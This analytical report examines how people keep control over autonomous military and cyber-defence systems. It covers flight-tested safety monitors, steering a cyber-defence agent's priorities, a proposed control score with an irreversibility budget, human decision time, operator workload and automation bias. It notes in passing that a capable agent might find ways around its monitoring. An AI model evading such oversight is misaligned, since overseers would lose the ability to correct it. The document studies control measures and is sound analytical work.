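In September 2024, the team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. In one, a pilot at just under 21,000 feet tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the jet between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed a limit of 4 g. The measured force went over the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to commands. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 scenarios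 as successes, which is reasonable when the limit protects a pilot's comfort but would be less reasonable if it marked the edge of a no-fire zone.

In every test, the monitor supervised a human pilot rather than a neural network. Since it works the same way with either, a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good substitute. But the model used to predict the backup turn treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind, so the tests support the system more in calm air than in bad weather.

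People can still intervene when such a monitor is in use. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of uncrewed aircraft in which either the software or the pilot could trigger the emergency manoeuvre. The monitor can act when a person has too little time to, and the pilot can respond to dangers that nobody defined.

Run-time assurance works well for altitude, speed and distance because instruments can measure them. It works much less well for choosing targets. The backup is simply to hold fire, but to trigger it correctly, the monitor would have to detect that a target is, for example, a medical helicopter. A monitor that could do this reliably would be a better classifier than the one it supervises. Holding fire is also unsafe when the target is a hostile drone heading for a barracks. A flight-tested monitor is therefore evidence that a weapon will stay in its area, but very little evidence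 that it will attack the right targets there.

### Autonomous cyber defence

Network defenders have strong reasons to let software act alone. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. An administrator who takes two days to approve a repair would often be too late.

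People can give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated security centre with an assistant called CyberAlly. At first, people reviewed every alert it flagged. As it proved accurate, particularly at classifying phishing emails and sorting unusual events, they moved to supervising its routine classifications. In later phases, it isolated computers and quarantined known threats by itself, under set rules.

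This seems sensible as long as there is separate evidence for each kind of freedom the assistant is given. An assistant that is good at recognising phishing emails may not know which computers a hospital can do without. Isolating the wrong computer can stop someone's work, whereas a wrong label wastes an analyst's time.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes setting the limits first, using an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its automation may drive, such as motorways in daylight. The paper's version for networks defines which defensive actions the agent may take and when people must still be able to intervene. It also requires logs that reveal tampering, a way to bring people into decisions, prepared procedures for undoing actions, and controls for moving to a safe state.

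That last requirement is difficult to meet on a network. A drone can hover, but a network may have no state that is safe for everyone, since cutting all connections disrupts the hospital as well as the attacker. Kang and colleagues illustrate their framework with an audit table that gives pass or fail results for two kinds of failure. The table shows that an auditor could apply the rules, but not that the rules prevent harm.

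### The Kitware experiment

Mission limits restrict what an agent may do. The October 2026 study of the Kitware cyber-defence agent tests a way for people to change a trained agent's priorities without retraining it. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the study.

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted the agent to protect one of three properties, each of which depends on servers that its original reward left out. Confidentiality, keeping data secret, depends on the authentication and database servers. Integrity, keeping data unaltered, depends on the authentication and front-end servers. Availability, keeping services running, depends on all three servers.

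They built a second policy for each priority. It scores every action by how much it helps, measures how far that score falls short of the best attainable one, and gives the closest actions the highest probabilities. As described earlier, the agent then draws its action from a blend of the two policies:

π = (1 − α) π_RL + α π_align

Here π_RL is the trained agent's probability for an action and π_align is the second policy's. Suppose the trained agent would restore the database server 2 percent of the time and the second policy would restore it 80 percent of the time. The probability of restoring it is then 2 percent at α = 0, 21.5 percent at α = 0.25, 41 percent at α = 0.5, and 80 percent at α = 1.

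Changing α therefore changes the odds of each action from the next step onwards. The trained network stays the same, so setting α back to 0 restores the original agent exactly. But changing α does not prohibit any action. If the trained agent chooses a harmful action 90 percent of the time, the adjusted agent still chooses it at least 45 percent of the time at α = 0.5. As with preference feedback, operators need a fixed limit to rule an action out.

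Mujtaba and colleagues compared fixed values of α with agents retrained using a bonus for the priority. They also tried an adaptive rule that sets α to 1 when an attacker has hit one of the relevant servers and to 0 otherwise. For each method, they trained five agents with different random seeds, and they ran 100 games per test.

The alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the priority. The damage score combines harm to all three priorities, with confidentiality counting for 60 percent. Rewards are negative, so those closer to zero are better. The table gives the results for confidentiality, against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for the important servers.

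| Defender | Alignment, 16 machines | Reward | Damage | Alignment, 61 machines | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Original agent | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Retrained, largest bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
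| Adaptive rule | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |

In the network of 16 machines, retraining worked best. Averaged over the three priorities, the retrained agents scored about 0.91 and kept most of their reward. Their scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.74 with 46 machines and from 0.00 to 0.21 with 61. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare and too diluted for the larger agents to learn from. They gave agents in larger networks proportionally more training but kept the original agent's other settings, so better-tuned retraining might work better in larger networks.

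With full steering (α = 1), the score stayed at about 1.0 in every network. This is expected, because the score measures how often the agent does what the second policy favours, and at α = 1 the second policy makes every choice. The fully steered agent protected the chosen servers but neglected almost everything else, and in both networks in the table it earned a worse reward than a defender that only watched.

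The damage scores are more informative than the alignment scores. For confidentiality, α = 0.5 prevented nearly as much damage as α = 1 with a fraction of the drawbacks, so an operator would have little reason to use α = 1. How badly retraining failed also depended on the priority. With 61 machines, the agents retrained for confidentiality still limited the damage to 0.35. Those retrained for availability did no better than the original agent, at 0.61, while full steering and the adaptive rule both reached 0.08. Steering for integrity hardly changed the damage score with 61 machines, possibly in part because integrity counts for only 20 percent of it.

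The adaptive rule scored about 0.52 on alignment in all the networks, but it prevented almost as much damage as full steering because it intervened when it mattered. Against the wandering attacker, it was barely better than leaving α at 0.5. It did better against an attacker that knew the layout of the 16-machine network and went straight for the servers that hold confidential data. It cut that attacker's damage to 0.17, compared with 0.28 for α = 0.5, and earned a better reward.

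Its weakness is that it reacts one step late, because the agent detects a compromised server only at the step after the attack. This is like a run-time assurance monitor that switches after the vehicle has crossed the safety limit. The delay may be tolerable when the agent can restore the server, but not when the attacker has already copied its data. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest a rule that raises α at early signs of an attack, which would bring the design closer to a monitor that switches in time.

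The experiments were run in simulation, and the study describes no human operator. The researchers chose the fixed values of α, and a program applied the adaptive rule. They list learning from human feedback as future work. The results therefore show that the control works when someone sets it well, but not that a tired administrator would know whether to set α to 0.3 or 0.8 during an attack, or would notice what the rest of the network was losing.

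### Matching safeguards to the level of autonomy

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a model that gives each level of autonomy its own form of human involvement. They work at the US National Defense University, but the views are their own.

| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the output |
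| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts their results | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out narrow tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Intervene at planned points and hold compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a defined mission | Build in ethical constraints and clear accountability |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Keep institutional control, validate before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

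At the first two levels, people do their work when the decision comes up, while at the last two they do most of it beforehand. An interceptor that launches by itself within a set area would probably be at level 4, so under the model its designers and whoever authorises its use bear most of the responsibility. Annett and Giordano argue that the danger comes mainly from weaker human engagement, not simply from greater autonomy.

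SYNTHComm, a proposed command model, is meant to keep people engaged. It requires human approval at defined points of escalation, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that auditors can check. Commanders would adjust autonomy to the mission, involving people more when the risk is high and less when time is short.

A drone attack on a base beside a town is both high-risk and urgent, and the model doesn't specify which should take priority. Annett and Giordano report no test of the table or of SYNTHComm. Some evidence supports individual components, such as limits that a monitor enforces in flight, but level 4 still lists "embedded ethical constraints" without a method for implementing them.

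### A running score for human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a governance framework for military AI agents that treats control as something to measure throughout a mission. It is mainly for agents built on language models, which interpret orders and make their own plans. Software would track six things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of its instructions matches what the operator meant;
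- how much its behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the intended change;
- how far its confidence in key judgments differs from the operator's;
- how much of its "irreversibility budget" is left;
- how recently the operator confirmed its state at a checkpoint;
- what share of a group of agents still responds correctly.

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six scores. Taking the minimum makes sense because perfect communication is of little use if the agent ignores corrections. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, people check more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4, it needs explicit authorisation for each action. Below 0.2, it goes to a predefined safe state, such as returning to base. As the score falls, people would move from supervising the agent (on the loop) to approving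 each action (in the loop). Sahoo wants software outside the agent to enforce these restrictions, because a capable agent might otherwise find ways around its monitoring.

The irreversibility budget is the most original part. Each action gets a score for how hard it is to undo, from 0 for something like reading a database to 1 for something like authorising a weapon's release. When the agent has used up its budget, it must stop and ask for more. This could catch a series of small steps that each look harmless but together commit a force to an attack.

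However, the arithmetic needs to be fixed because it can freeze an agent's budget too early. Suppose a commander gives an agent a budget of 5, and each shot uses 1. After three shots, the remaining share is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. That lowers the whole score to 0.4 or less, so the rules freeze the budget. The agent can't use its last two shots, even though the commander allowed them and nothing has gone wrong.

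Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one moves only 40 percent of its sensor time off that target, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and by the 45th minute the score has risen to 0.86.

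Sahoo invented this scenario and all its numbers, so it illustrates how the framework is meant to work but isn't evidence that it does. The score's return to 0.86 is also inconsistent with the remaining budget, which is down to 0.71 by the 33rd minute. Spent budget doesn't come back, so the score can't return to 0.86 unless the commander grants more, which the scenario doesn't mention.

No one has yet tested the score, the thresholds or the budget on real agents, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration. An enemy could also try to lower the score, for example by feeding in strange data, so that the drones restrict themselves at a critical moment. Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret.

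Oversight is also a lot of work for the commander in the scenario, who has to watch six measures for eight drones, confirm checkpoints every 15 minutes, and send the drones small test corrections to see whether they still obey. Sahoo lists this workload as a limitation and suggests that another AI could take over the routine monitoring, though someone would then have to supervise that AI too.

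## Is there time for a person to intervene?

An approval button or an abort command only works if someone can use it before the weapon hits. A reviewer may not have time for even one decision during a fast attack, or may have too many decisions to give each one enough time. An army can reduce each reviewer's workload by adding reviewers, but this doesn't give them more time during a fast attack.

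### A time budget for one missile

Suppose the army base's radar first sees a missile 25 km away. At 300 m/s, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. At 900 m/s, it arrives in about 28. The operator gets only part of this time, because the defence has to complete five steps:

1. Detection. The radar takes several sweeps to confirm that it is tracking a real object.
2. Classification. Software compares the object's speed, height and path with those of known aircraft and missiles.
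3. Human decision. The operator judges whether to fire.
4. Transmission. The command reaches the launcher, which gets ready.
5. Effect. The interceptor flies out and must meet the missile at a safe distance from the base.

If the radar sees the missile at distance D, the interceptor must meet it at distance d, and the missile flies at speed v, the time left for the operator is

t_human = (D − d) / v − (t_detect + t_classify + t_transmit + t_flight)

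The table assumes that the interceptor must meet the missile 5 km out, and that detection takes 5 seconds, classification 3, transmission 2 and the interceptor's flight 10.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it reaches the base | 83 s | 28 s |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Time the other four steps take | 20 s | 20 s |
| Time left for the operator | 47 s | 2 s |

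The missile is three times as fast, but the operator has only about a twentieth of the time because the other steps still take 20 seconds. These delays are invented, but in any defence with fixed delays, a faster missile reduces the operator's time by a larger proportion than it reduces the total time.

Small improvements elsewhere in the system can therefore give the operator much more time. A radar with 9 km more range adds ten seconds against the faster missile. The base could also launch as soon as the software classifies the missile and let the operator decide while the interceptor is in the air. This gives the operator about 12 seconds instead of 2, but it wastes an interceptor whenever the operator aborts, and the abort command has to reach the interceptor.

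Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the studies it cites for this tested drivers in automated cars, whose task is quite different from distinguishing a missile from an airliner.

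The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, so it would not cover the base's missile defence. It would mostly apply to attacks that can wait much longer, so a five-second delay is a very low requirement. The group says the delay is necessary for human judgment but does not guarantee it.

### Russia's jet drones

Ukraine has faced this problem since the summer of 2026. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered attack drones in June and about 2,800 in August, according to UNN's *Russian jet-powered UAVs are making Ukraine's mobile air defense teams ineffective*, which cites The Times. Fakti.bg's *Russia surprises Ukraine with jet drones* reports that the jet drones reach about 600 km/h, roughly three times the speed of the older, propeller-driven Shahed. Ukraine's mobile fire teams, which shoot at drones with machine guns, have about 60 seconds to respond to an older drone but only about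 six for a jet-powered one.

A Ukrainian serviceman gives the same two figures in 24 Канал's *Чому реактивні дрони не збивають на кордоні*, citing soldiers he had talked to. He says the 60 seconds include detecting the drone, aiming and firing. Tripling a drone's speed should cut 60 seconds to 20, not to six. Fixed delays may explain part of the difference, as in the missile example, or the figures may be rough.

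One gun crew has six seconds, but the air defence as a whole has longer. A jet drone takes half an hour to fly 300 km over Ukraine at 600 km/h. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* describes how Ukraine tracked the older drones with acoustic sensors, spotters and a shared digital map. If the same network can follow the jets, an officer can decide to attack one many minutes before any gunner sees it. The gunner or the interceptor still has to aim within seconds, but aiming is much easier to automate safely than deciding what to attack.

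Even at close range, how long the operator has depends on how the interceptor approaches. Ukraine's Zirka interceptor can recognise a drone with its camera from up to 1 km away, according to El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial* (2026). The operator then confirms the target, and the software takes over tracking. If the Zirka and its target fly towards each other at 400 km/h each, they cover that kilometre in 4.5 seconds. If the Zirka chases the target from behind and is 40 km/h faster, it needs 90 seconds. The chase gives the operator more time but lets the enemy drone get closer to whatever it is attacking.

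### How many vehicles can one person handle?

An operator who has plenty of time for one drone may not have enough for ten. Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula equivalent to

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to attend to it. If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 15 seconds, one operator can handle five vehicles, attending to the other four while the first runs by itself.

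This is an average, and it assumes the vehicles need help one at a time. If all five need help at once, the last one waits a minute before the operator looks at it. The operator may also need time to remember what each vehicle was doing. If that takes five seconds, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to four.

The formula also makes hasty supervision look efficient. An operator who spends five seconds on each vehicle can handle 13 of them, but has only those five seconds to notice that a target is a bus. Fan-out measures how many vehicles a person can keep working, not how well the person judges what the vehicles do.

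In an early experiment by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people directed simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though the experimenters thought the number depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that puts the limit at eight to twelve. A regulatory limit of, say, ten drones per operator would therefore be too strict for some missions and far too loose for others.

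### Why a small increase in cases can cause long delays

People who review proposed targets usually don't get them at regular intervals. The standard single-server queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, that one person handles them in turn, and that the time per review also varies randomly. If μ is the average number of cases the reviewer can clear per hour and λ the average number that arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

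W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table shows the result for a reviewer who can clear 20 cases an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 20 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

The review takes three minutes on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Delays grow sharply because cases sometimes arrive in clusters, and a reviewer who is busy 95 percent of the time has almost no spare time to catch up.

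When 19 cases arrive an hour, adding a second reviewer to the queue would cut the average time to a decision from an hour to just under four minutes. But the existing reviewer could cut it to about five and a half minutes by spending two minutes on each case instead of three. Faster review helps nearly as much and needs no extra staff, so a busy headquarters will be tempted to rush.

The model gives a long-run average for random arrivals, but an enemy can cause longer waits by sending everything at once. If 20 cases arrive together, the reviewer finishes the last one an hour later, even after an idle morning. Decoys lower the cost of such an attack. The 1,900 drones that Russia launched in the week of 22 November included decoys called Parody, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

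Slow drones can also overwhelm a defence through numbers alone. RUSI describes a Patriot air-defence system that faced 75 of the older drones in succession. The defenders shot down 73, but the Patriot was damaged. RUSI doesn't say whether the crew ran out of attention, missiles or something else, so the incident is better evidence of the whole system's capacity than of human workload.

The number of reviewers needed for decision-support software can be manageable. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify 12,000 assets a week, or about 71 an hour. At three minutes each, checking all of them would take at least four people on duty day and night. If a proper check takes half an hour, it would take at least 36. Not every identification becomes a proposed attack, which reduces the load. But Ukraine is short of people, and The Cipher Brief reports that its frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent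 of their authorised strength.

### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA field exercises have put more than 100 air and ground vehicles under one commander. If one person attended to 100 vehicles individually, at 15 seconds per interaction, each vehicle would have to operate unattended for almost 25 minutes at a time.

The commanders could do this because they directed the swarm as a group. Oregon State University explains that a commander selected a "play", much as a quarterback does in American football, and could adjust it slightly. In an exercise at Fort Campbell, one person directed 130 robots that scouted mock buildings. An engineer on the project says in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator dealt with them "as a collective, not as individuals".

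*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The overloads seem to have been short. In one particularly difficult exercise lasting several days, they took up only 3 percent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum.

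The timing of operators' overload may matter more than its duration. ZME Science reports that overload often came from having to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, rather than from the number of robots. A swarm most needs a person's judgment at those times.

The exercises are good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm in realistic conditions, but they are not evidence that the same person could stop one robot from attacking the wrong building. The commander is on the loop for the overall plan but may effectively be out of the loop for each robot's actions.

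In combat, the size of the swarm would also change as the enemy shoots vehicles down or reinforcements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, using 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

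Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by only two drones. When the change was eight or more, accuracy fell if the swarm grew and rose if it shrank. People also tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the swarm had already been that size in the previous clip. The study is small, and spotting a missing dot is much simpler than supervising weapons, but it suggests that a commander who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may perform worst just after the handover.

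### What Ukraine's autonomous drones do

In Ukrainian announcements, "autonomous" often means that a drone steers itself while a person decides what to attack. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that automates 95 percent of an interception, from launch to destruction. An operator still selects the target and gives the order to attack, so the system has a human in the loop. United24 Media reported on the system, made by MaXon Systems, under the headline *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*.

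The ministry says the system succeeded in combat tests in the Kharkiv region, but gives no number of interceptions or misses. It also doesn't explain how it calculated the 95 percent figure.

The Octopus drone may be an exception. The Cipher Brief says it doesn't need a person to approve each intercept, but cites no source. The claim is plausible, but RUSI describes only image recognition that guides the drone in the last phase of its flight, which doesn't show that the software chose the target.

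Evidence for other drones is even weaker. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Guided LITAVR Interceptor Drone in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes the LITAVR as identifying and attacking targets autonomously but doesn't specify whether a person picks the target first. In October, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that a new interceptor had shot down two jet drones. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone*, he called interception without an operator the goal, which implies that the drone couldn't yet do it.

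A shortage of skilled pilots also gives manufacturers a reason to automate. An engineer at the Ukrainian company SkyFall told DroneXL (2026) that the company could make 50,000 interceptors a month, but training enough pilots was the bottleneck. The pilot of an older interceptor, the Sting, had to fly it into the target and set off the explosive by hand. Software that flies the interceptor eases this shortage and can still leave the choice of target to a person.

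Ukraine's results against the jets have improved. In the autumn, it was stopping 50 to 60 percent of them, according to Guardian figures relayed by Fakti.bg. In the week of 22 November, it stopped 77 percent of 1,126 jets and 91 percent of the slower drones, UA.News reports. These are the Ukrainian military's own figures. Ukraine has not disclosed the reason for the improvement, according to Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026), which suggests it was probably better organisation of interceptor drones. The figures therefore can't show whether reducing human control contributed.

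### When the link fails

If jamming cuts the link to a drone, the operator can't intervene, however much time there is. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can call off a mistaken attack once the link is cut.

A drone that loses its link can fly home, continue towards a target a person has already chosen, or search for a target itself. Most terminal guidance systems do the second. For example, an operator marks a truck, jamming cuts the link 500 metres away, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. At 30 m/s, that takes about 17 seconds, during which the operator can't call off the attack if a bus stops next to the truck. Artillery crews already accept a similar risk, since they can't recall a shell after firing it.

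A drone that searches for its own target is a much bigger change, because no person has seen what it will attack. Drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to do this when jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The brief report doesn't include the name of any drone or how often drones do this.

A drone that starts searching for targets when it loses its link to the operator gives the enemy some control over when it operates unsupervised. The enemy can switch on a jammer when the drone is near decoys or civilians. A commander can reduce this risk by permitting a search only in a set area and for a set time, and otherwise having the drone return home.

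Links can fail without jamming too. Ukraine also uses the Starlink satellite network to control interceptors. In October, speed limits on Starlink terminals slowed its drones, and Ukrainian officials said the drones could no longer reliably catch the jets, Fakti.bg reports.

Keeping a person in the loop may require less communication than flying a drone by remote control. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Paul Scharre, who argues that people only need to authorise a weapon's targets, not steer it, and that they can often give that authorisation with little delay. Steering requires a continuous video feed, but an authorisation might need only one picture and a short reply, which could get through during a brief gap in the jamming. However, a picture may miss something that a video would show.

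### Will an enemy without human checks win?

Semafor reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

The Cipher Brief published a fuller version of the argument, which treats fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can make the first two steps almost instant, but if a person decides, the cycle still runs at human speed. An enemy that removes the person can act many times faster, so the side that keeps its human check loses. The article applies this only to certain decisions in which speed is becoming decisive, and recommends that people keep making most of the others.

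Even for those decisions, the conclusion follows only if the human decision takes up much of the cycle and acting sooner brings a real advantage. If a strike takes 40 minutes from detection to impact and approval takes five minutes of that, removing approval shortens the cycle by 12.5 percent. If an interception takes ten seconds and approval takes five of those seconds, removing approval halves the time.

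The argument is strongest for point defence, where a system protects a base or ship against incoming missiles. An operator with two seconds to respond to the 900 m/s missile in the example can't make a considered decision, and waiting for one could mean losing the base. The targets are also objects, and people can set the area and conditions beforehand. This supports putting the operator on the loop during an attack, but not in general. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, propose that systems wait for human consent except when the time available is close to zero. They haven't tested this rule, but it suits point defence because the available time varies. The same base might have 47 seconds against a slower missile.

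**Cyber defence.** The argument that people are too slow to intervene is strong for some actions. The Zero Day Clock projects that attackers will, on average, exploit a newly disclosed software flaw within an hour by the end of 2026 and within a minute by 2028. A person who needs ten minutes to approve a repair can keep up if the average is a day, but not if it is a minute. These are projections, though, and the clock records the first known attack anywhere, so a particular network may be attacked later. Many defenders are slow because they planned their repair schedules on the assumption that they had months, and removing the final approval wouldn't fix that. Acting first and reviewing afterwards works for isolating a computer, but an automatic repair to a hospital's main database deserves more caution, because a bad repair could do as much harm as the attack.

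The argument that there is no time for a person to intervene is weakest for planned strikes. A bridge doesn't move, so an officer can spend an hour checking whether civilians use it. A mobile rocket launcher may leave within ten minutes, but that still allows a two-minute review if someone is ready to do it. The Cipher Brief reports that cheap drones and AI have cut the time from spotting a target to striking it from days to minutes. Minutes are enough for many checks, as long as commanders don't send reviewers more cases than they can handle.

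Commanders have some choice over how many cases they send for review. A base has to respond to an incoming missile before it hits, but the enemy doesn't set the number of planned strikes per day, even in a campaign as fast as the 2026 war with Iran. Delay can still be dangerous, because a launcher that isn't destroyed in the morning may fire again in the afternoon. Commanders have to weigh that risk against the mistakes a review would catch.

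Ukraine's experience also supports the argument less than the urgency of the air war suggests. Russia gained its advantage in the summer with jet engines and large numbers, and the reports on its drones don't attribute that advantage to removing human checks. According to Fakti.bg, one Ukrainian manufacturer told The Guardian that the main obstacle to responding was a shortage of small jet engines. SkyFall's engineer blamed a shortage of pilots, and neither of them blamed the time it takes a person to approve an attack.

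Acting faster can even be a disadvantage when munitions are scarce. One army might attack 100 proposed targets an hour without review, of which 70 are genuine, while its enemy reviews each proposal and attacks only 60 an hour, of which 57 are genuine. With unlimited munitions, the faster army hits more genuine targets, along with 30 wrong ones. If each side has only 50 munitions, the faster army hits 35 genuine targets on average and the slower one hits 47 or 48.

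## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a wrong target because the software recommended it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the base's software labels a supply helicopter as a hostile drone, and the operator launches an interceptor at it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the software might miss a drone flying low along the river, and the operator doesn't look at the radar picture because they are waiting for an alert.

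People who find that a system works well tend to check it less often, a habit psychologists call complacency. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. People who stop checking also start to lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. If the system then fails, they have to work out what it was doing before they can correct it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, although it also affects people who are officially in or on the loop.

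Designers sometimes keep people off the controls on purpose. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and a pilot's corrections would make a crash more likely. The flight manual still instructs pilots to monitor the launch closely. That is reasonable for a launch lasting a few seconds, but monitoring a screen that closely for a whole shift is much harder.

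People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would have been better. Both mistakes have contributed to deaths in military service, including in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns.

### The aviation experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not.

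When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Students would have done better on these events without the aid.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire message. Nearly all shut down the engine, although its other indicators were normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. This makes such errors harder to investigate, because a reviewer may sincerely report having checked evidence that did not exist.

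*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment on what happens when people have to take over from an automated system. Participants chose routes for a car with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the whole decision to the system took longer to decide by themselves and understood the situation less well than those who had worked without it.

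### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but people may notice a smaller share of them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers were responsible for three flight tasks at once, with software handling one of them, monitoring the engine. They noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. This complacency disappeared when monitoring the engine was their only task, so workload was part of the cause.

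One reason people miss the machine's mistakes is that they rarely see any. The Avengers platform makes 71 identifications an hour. If one in 100 were wrong, someone reviewing all of them would encounter an error about every 85 minutes. At one in 10,000, the gap would be about 140 hours, or more than three working weeks.

Another reason is that deferring to a reliable system is often sensible. Suppose the base's software sorts aircraft into hostile and friendly with 99 percent accuracy, an operator working alone is 90 percent accurate, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the two disagree 108 times. The operator is wrong in 99 of these disagreements (1,000 × 0.99 × 0.10), and the software is wrong in 9 (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90). An operator who knows only these figures should expect the software to be right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. But an operator who always defers will catch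 none of the software's errors.

If the software were only 80 percent accurate, the operator and the software would disagree 260 times, and the operator would be right in 180 of those cases. An operator who trusted their own judgment would then catch 180 of the software's 200 errors, or 90 percent, while the same operator would catch none of the more accurate system's errors.

Always deferring to the 99 percent system isn't automation bias in the strict sense, because its accuracy warrants that much reliance. To do better than always deferring, the operator needs something that distinguishes the 9 disagreements in which the operator is right from the 99 in which the software is right, such as a flight plan or a radio call to the aircraft. The army could also order operators to hold fire whenever they think an aircraft is friendly and the software disagrees. If hostile and friendly aircraft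 are equally common, that order would let about 11 hostile drones through for each friendly aircraft it saved.

### Nine thousand people and a set of aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the most ambitious test in a military setting. In this survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

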